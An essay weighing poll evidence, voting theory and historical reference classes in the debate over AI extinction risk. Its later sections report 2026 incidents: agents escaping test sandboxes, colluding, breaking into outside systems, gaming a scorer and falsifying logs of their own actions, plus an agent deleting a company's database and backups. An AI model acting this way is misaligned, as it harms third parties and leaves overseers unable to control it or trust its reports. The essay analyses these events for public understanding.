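*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) is more pessimistic about the same problem. It argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail when a leader is reliable, because voters who learn from the leader end up with correlated beliefs. This is compatible with Estlund's result, since he claims only that followers *can* remain independent and doesn't say how often real voters do.

Deference can pass on real evidence even when voters are not independent. Someone who fears AI because Hinton fears it has a good reason if Hinton understands the technology. But a million people who fear it only for that reason add no evidence beyond Hinton's opinion. Anyone who has already accounted for AI researchers' views, including their median estimate of 10% in the 2024 survey, should avoid counting those views again when they show up in polls of the public. The public's choice of whom to believe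 might be a little extra evidence, since people could have believed LeCun instead. But we could learn much from that choice only if we knew that people had heard both men's reasons.

### Better ways of combining opinions

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, and his colleagues developed a method that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method selects it even if most people said yes.

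In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and what share of others they guessed would say so. Respondents guessed 13%, but 9% thought so, so the surprisingly popular answer was that extinction so soon was not even moderately likely. This is only weak evidence. The method works when some people know something that others don't and realise that the others don't know it, but people on each side of the AI debate think they are the informed ones.

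Another method is to give more weight to people with better records. Kelly objects to counting everyone equally because it ignores what we know about who is reliable. If the judges are independent, and each is as good at recognising safety as danger, likelihood ratios give the correct weights. When someone who is right 80% of the time calls a thing dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous should be multiplied by 80/20, or 4. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the multiplier is 60/40, or 1.5. One 80% judge therefore outweighs three 60% judges, whose combined multiplier is about 3.4, but not four, whose combined multiplier is about 5.1. Someone who guesses has a multiplier of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

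We can't fill in these numbers for extinction, because nobody has a track record of predicting it, and people who have made good shorter-term forecasts about AI may not be as good at predicting extinction.

A poll result also has a likelihood ratio. Loren Meierding used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to defend the argument from common consent as a valid inductive argument. To apply the same reasoning to AI, we have to ask how probable the poll's majority would be if AI were safe. There would still have been *Terminator* films and worries about jobs, and journalists would have had reasons to report alarming predictions. But fewer leading researchers might have issued warnings.

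Suppose a majority like the 63% in Politico's poll had a 90% chance of appearing if AI were dangerous and a 60% chance if it were safe. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so someone who began with a 30% credence that AI is dangerous should raise it to 39%. Treating the 2,064 respondents as independent judges, each right 52% of the time, would give an absurdly large update. The 63% outnumber everyone else by about 540, and each extra vote would multiply the odds of danger by 52/48, so together they would multiply the odds by more than a billion billion.

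Other polls can help with the estimate. A quarter of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about alien invasion, so many people can worry about something without evidence that it is dangerous. More people were concerned about AI, but their number fell at first after 2023, even as AI systems improved. We might have expected it to rise if public opinion tracked the danger closely, so either opinion tracks the danger poorly or people had learned something reassuring about AI.

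### Evidence and the right to decide

People who cite polls on AI may mean that the public should decide how much risk to take, not that the majority is right about the danger. The argument for public choice doesn't depend on Condorcet's theorem. Suppose engineers tell the residents of a valley that a proposed dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing. A vote would be poor evidence about whether the engineers had calculated correctly, but the residents have a strong claim to decide whether anyone may build the dam above their homes.

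Americans can make a similar claim about AI. They would suffer from a disaster they had little say in causing, so they can reasonably demand independent safety standards, as most did in Quinnipiac's September poll, even if they think catastrophe is unlikely.

The right to decide may still depend partly on how well people judge. Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some of democracy's value comes from applying intelligence to political problems. If majorities were usually wrong about what would harm them, there would be less reason to let them decide. But the same reasoning might justify rule by a wise elite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object. Choosing such an elite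 would be especially hard for AI, because leading researchers contradict each other and many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them.

A poll is also a poor substitute for a democratic decision. Respondents usually answer within seconds, without hearing the other side, and their answers have no direct consequences. Discussion makes people's opinions less independent, because they end up sharing the same evidence, but it usually improves each person's judgment. A citizens' assembly that spent several weekends questioning both Hinton and LeCun would probably produce a better-informed answer than Politico's poll did, although it would need separate authority to decide for everyone.

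A majority in one country cannot consent for the whole world. Extinction would kill Kenyans and Indonesians as well as Americans, so they have as strong a claim as Americans to decide whether to take the risk.

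## The record of events: how the reasoning behind each intuition has fared

Nobody has a track record of predicting what machines smarter than people will do. But people with either intuition usually argue from past cases, and we can check how well that kind of argument has worked. The result depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case.

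### Animals and conquered peoples

Past cases involving large animals support the danger intuition most strongly. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300 and found moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms. Within about 150 years the moa were extinct. The settlers had nothing against them and only wanted food. European sailors discovered Steller's sea cow in 1741, and it was extinct less than thirty years later.

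People have had much less success wiping out small animals. We are far cleverer than rats and mosquitoes and have tried for centuries to get rid of them, but they breed quickly and live almost everywhere. Humans also live almost everywhere, but we breed slowly, as the moa did.

Human dominance came from accumulated tools and knowledge as well as intelligence. Our ancestors had brains about as large as ours for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a city, and their power grew as they accumulated tools and knowledge. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human power comes from technology. But gorillas never accumulated anything comparable, probably because they are less intelligent. A superintelligent machine also wouldn't need 100,000 years to catch up, since it could learn from what people have written down.

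Conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. There is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. The Spaniards had steel and horses, tens of thousands of people from rival cities fought alongside them, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The case shows that a small group with better technology can defeat a much larger one, especially with local help. An AI system might also find people willing to help it.

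But better-equipped invaders sometimes lose, as the Italians did in Ethiopia in 1896 and the Americans did in Vietnam. Conquest seldom kills everyone, either. Mexico's population collapsed in the century after Cortés, mostly because of disease, but millions of descendants of the conquered peoples live there today. Such conquests therefore fit extinction less well than they fit Cappelen and colleagues' broad definition of destruction, which includes a drastic and lasting fall in population.

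### Less capable people who stay in charge

People often control others who know far more than they do. Voters can remove a government that has the best economists in the country, and a hospital owner who can't read a scan can dismiss the radiologist. But the radiologist is better than the owner at only one thing. She needs her salary, she can't run the hospital alone, and if she tried to seize it, the police would stop her. The owner stays in charge because other people, who are just as capable as the radiologist, enforce the rules. If a machine outclassed everyone at nearly everything, the people enforcing the rules would be less capable than the machine.

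Even between people, this kind of control sometimes fails. Generals have overthrown many elected governments. In 2001 Enron's shareholders learned that the energy company's executives had hidden enormous debts from them, and their shares soon became almost worthless. Owning the company did little to protect them because they couldn't tell what its executives were doing. This weakens the argument that AI is safe because people own it.

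In Hinton's example of a baby and its mother, the gap in ability is much larger, and the baby's safety depends on the mother caring about it. Over millions of years, evolution made mothers care, because those who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. AI developers would have to produce a similar concern through training, and find out whether they had succeeded before the machine became too powerful to correct.

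The outcome in each of these cases depended on how large the gap was, whether the stronger side needed the weaker, and whether their aims conflicted. So it would be a mistake to turn a count of the cases into a probability. A list made up mostly of extinct animals would give a much higher figure than one made up mostly of employers.

### The record of software

Far more cases support the tool intuition, because nearly all software has run only when someone started it. Software has still done harm that nobody intended. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and several of them died. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But these programs were carrying out instructions that people had written or installed badly, rather than searching for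 a way round an obstacle.

We can calculate how much a record without disasters proves. If each case has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* cases without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the risk in each case is below about 3/*n*. After a million harmless programs, that limit is about 3 in a million.

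But that applies only to more programs of the same kind. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a newer kind. If we had watched 1,000 of them without seeing one cause a disaster, the risk from each could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the next 1,000 would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster.

### Predictions of catastrophe that failed

People with the tool intuition can also point to a long series of false alarms. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million that decade, and food production grew faster than the population, partly because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice.

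In the late 1990s many people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Only minor failures followed, and the world economy grew strongly that year. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, so the warnings may have helped prevent a disaster. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

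In 2008 two men asked an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider has run for most of the time since, and no black hole has appeared.

These failures are a good reason to be sceptical of a prediction of catastrophe if you know nothing else about it. But a list of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. A fair list would include the warning engineers gave, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, that the cold could damage its seals. It would also include confident denials. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within days Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

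### Why survival proves less than it seems

People with the danger intuition can reply that no list of past predictions could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The absence of such a prediction therefore doesn't show whether the risk was low or we were lucky.

This reply can be taken too far. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Our survival may likewise be evidence against the idea that past technology was almost certain to kill us.

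Humanity's survival so far would be little evidence against a smaller risk, even if it counted in full as evidence. Suppose you think it equally likely that past technology carried no risk of extinction or a 10% risk. Survival is certain in the first case and 90% likely in the second, so it should raise your confidence that there was no risk only from 50% to about 53%. Survival would also be no evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet.

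Physicists avoided this problem when they assessed the collider. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions throughout the universe, and if those collisions made dangerous black holes, the black holes would have destroyed very dense stars. Astronomers can see that such stars still exist, and could have seen if the stars had been destroyed. We have no other civilisations to observe in the case of AI, but we can look for smaller incidents that people survived, which would probably come first if AI systems were going to escape human control.

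### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models' cybersecurity skills. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. They gained both, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

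Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their task. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, whereas many early news stories said they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and managed to falsify small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. Some of these figures are rough, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse most of the material.

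The test itself contributed to the attack. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198. Some of those tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. The attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

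The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

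The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, noted that the attack would then be wrong, and reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

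Some of the incidents of 2026 happened outside tests of hacking ability. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into difficulty during routine work for a company and deleted the company's database and all the backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings.

### How defenders of the tool view responded

Several critics say nothing went "rogue". In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI built a system to break into computers and was then careless about where it could go. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the models have no autonomy or intent. She thinks talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI because it makes the company look less to blame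 and its products more powerful. The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, whom Häggström quotes in *Going rogue*, likewise blames the people who designed the test and relaxed its security.

Plenty of evidence points to negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company admits that one of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. It also says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software used with its public chatbot made models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

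Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but it doesn't explain why they did something that needed stopping. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger gets out, the zookeeper is to blame, but the tiger still left on its own, which a tool like a hammer can't do. Newport himself says that these models' plans often don't match what people intend, which is a large concession for someone defending the idea that software is just a tool. He wrote this in July, a month before the investigators reported that agents had recognised they were outside their task.

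The argument about intent also matters less than it seems, because Hugging Face's systems were just as exposed whether or not the agents had anything we would call a desire. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

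In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues instead that companies encourage cheating by training models to score well on narrow measures. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded some of the same kinds of cheating partly supports him. But OpenAI hadn't meant to teach its models to cheat, so his explanation is reassuring only if developers can reliably avoid teaching such behavior by accident.

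Narayanan and Kapoor gave a more detailed reply in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, on their site AI as Normal Technology. They agree that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They think AI companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. But they say that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in better methods.

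This position is more cautious than the one Narayanan and Kapoor took in 2025, when they wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that keeping control would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The two positions are compatible, since steady research need not involve a breakthrough. Still, they say new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, and they are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

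### What the incidents change

The incidents refute the claim that software does only what its users intend. Ordinary bugs had already disproved it, but people could reply that a faulty program was still following its instructions. OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to get past restrictions, and many continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

But the tool intuition is about extinction, and the incidents are far from refuting it. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut them down once it noticed. They got in each other's way and misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which argues that losing control of AI could cause a global catastrophe within ten years, accepts that none of the incidents so far has done significant damage. But it adds that a similar group of agents might have attacked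 a hospital or a bank, and that companies have already trained more capable systems.

Events have supported some of the reasoning behind the danger intuition. Russell's reason for expecting machines to protect themselves is also a reason to expect them to seek anything else that would help them succeed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. LeCun may be right that such behaviour appears only if people build it in, but people can evidently build it in without meaning to.

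How much these incidents should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Tom, for example, might start out thinking there is a 5% chance that advanced AI could end humanity. Such incidents were fairly likely either way, because companies in a hurry make mistakes with technology that they later learn to control. If Tom thinks the incidents were twice as likely in a world where AI could end humanity as in one where it couldn't, he should raise his estimate to a little under 10%. Someone who dismissed the danger because they believed software never acts against its owners' wishes has lost that reason and may need to change their mind much more.

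According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. A rising count proves little by itself, because companies are now looking harder and running more agents. Results from companies that have adopted the precautions OpenAI lacked in July would be more informative. If agents there still break out as they become more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control will be hard to defend, but if breakouts become rarer, people who expect humans to lose control will have to explain why.
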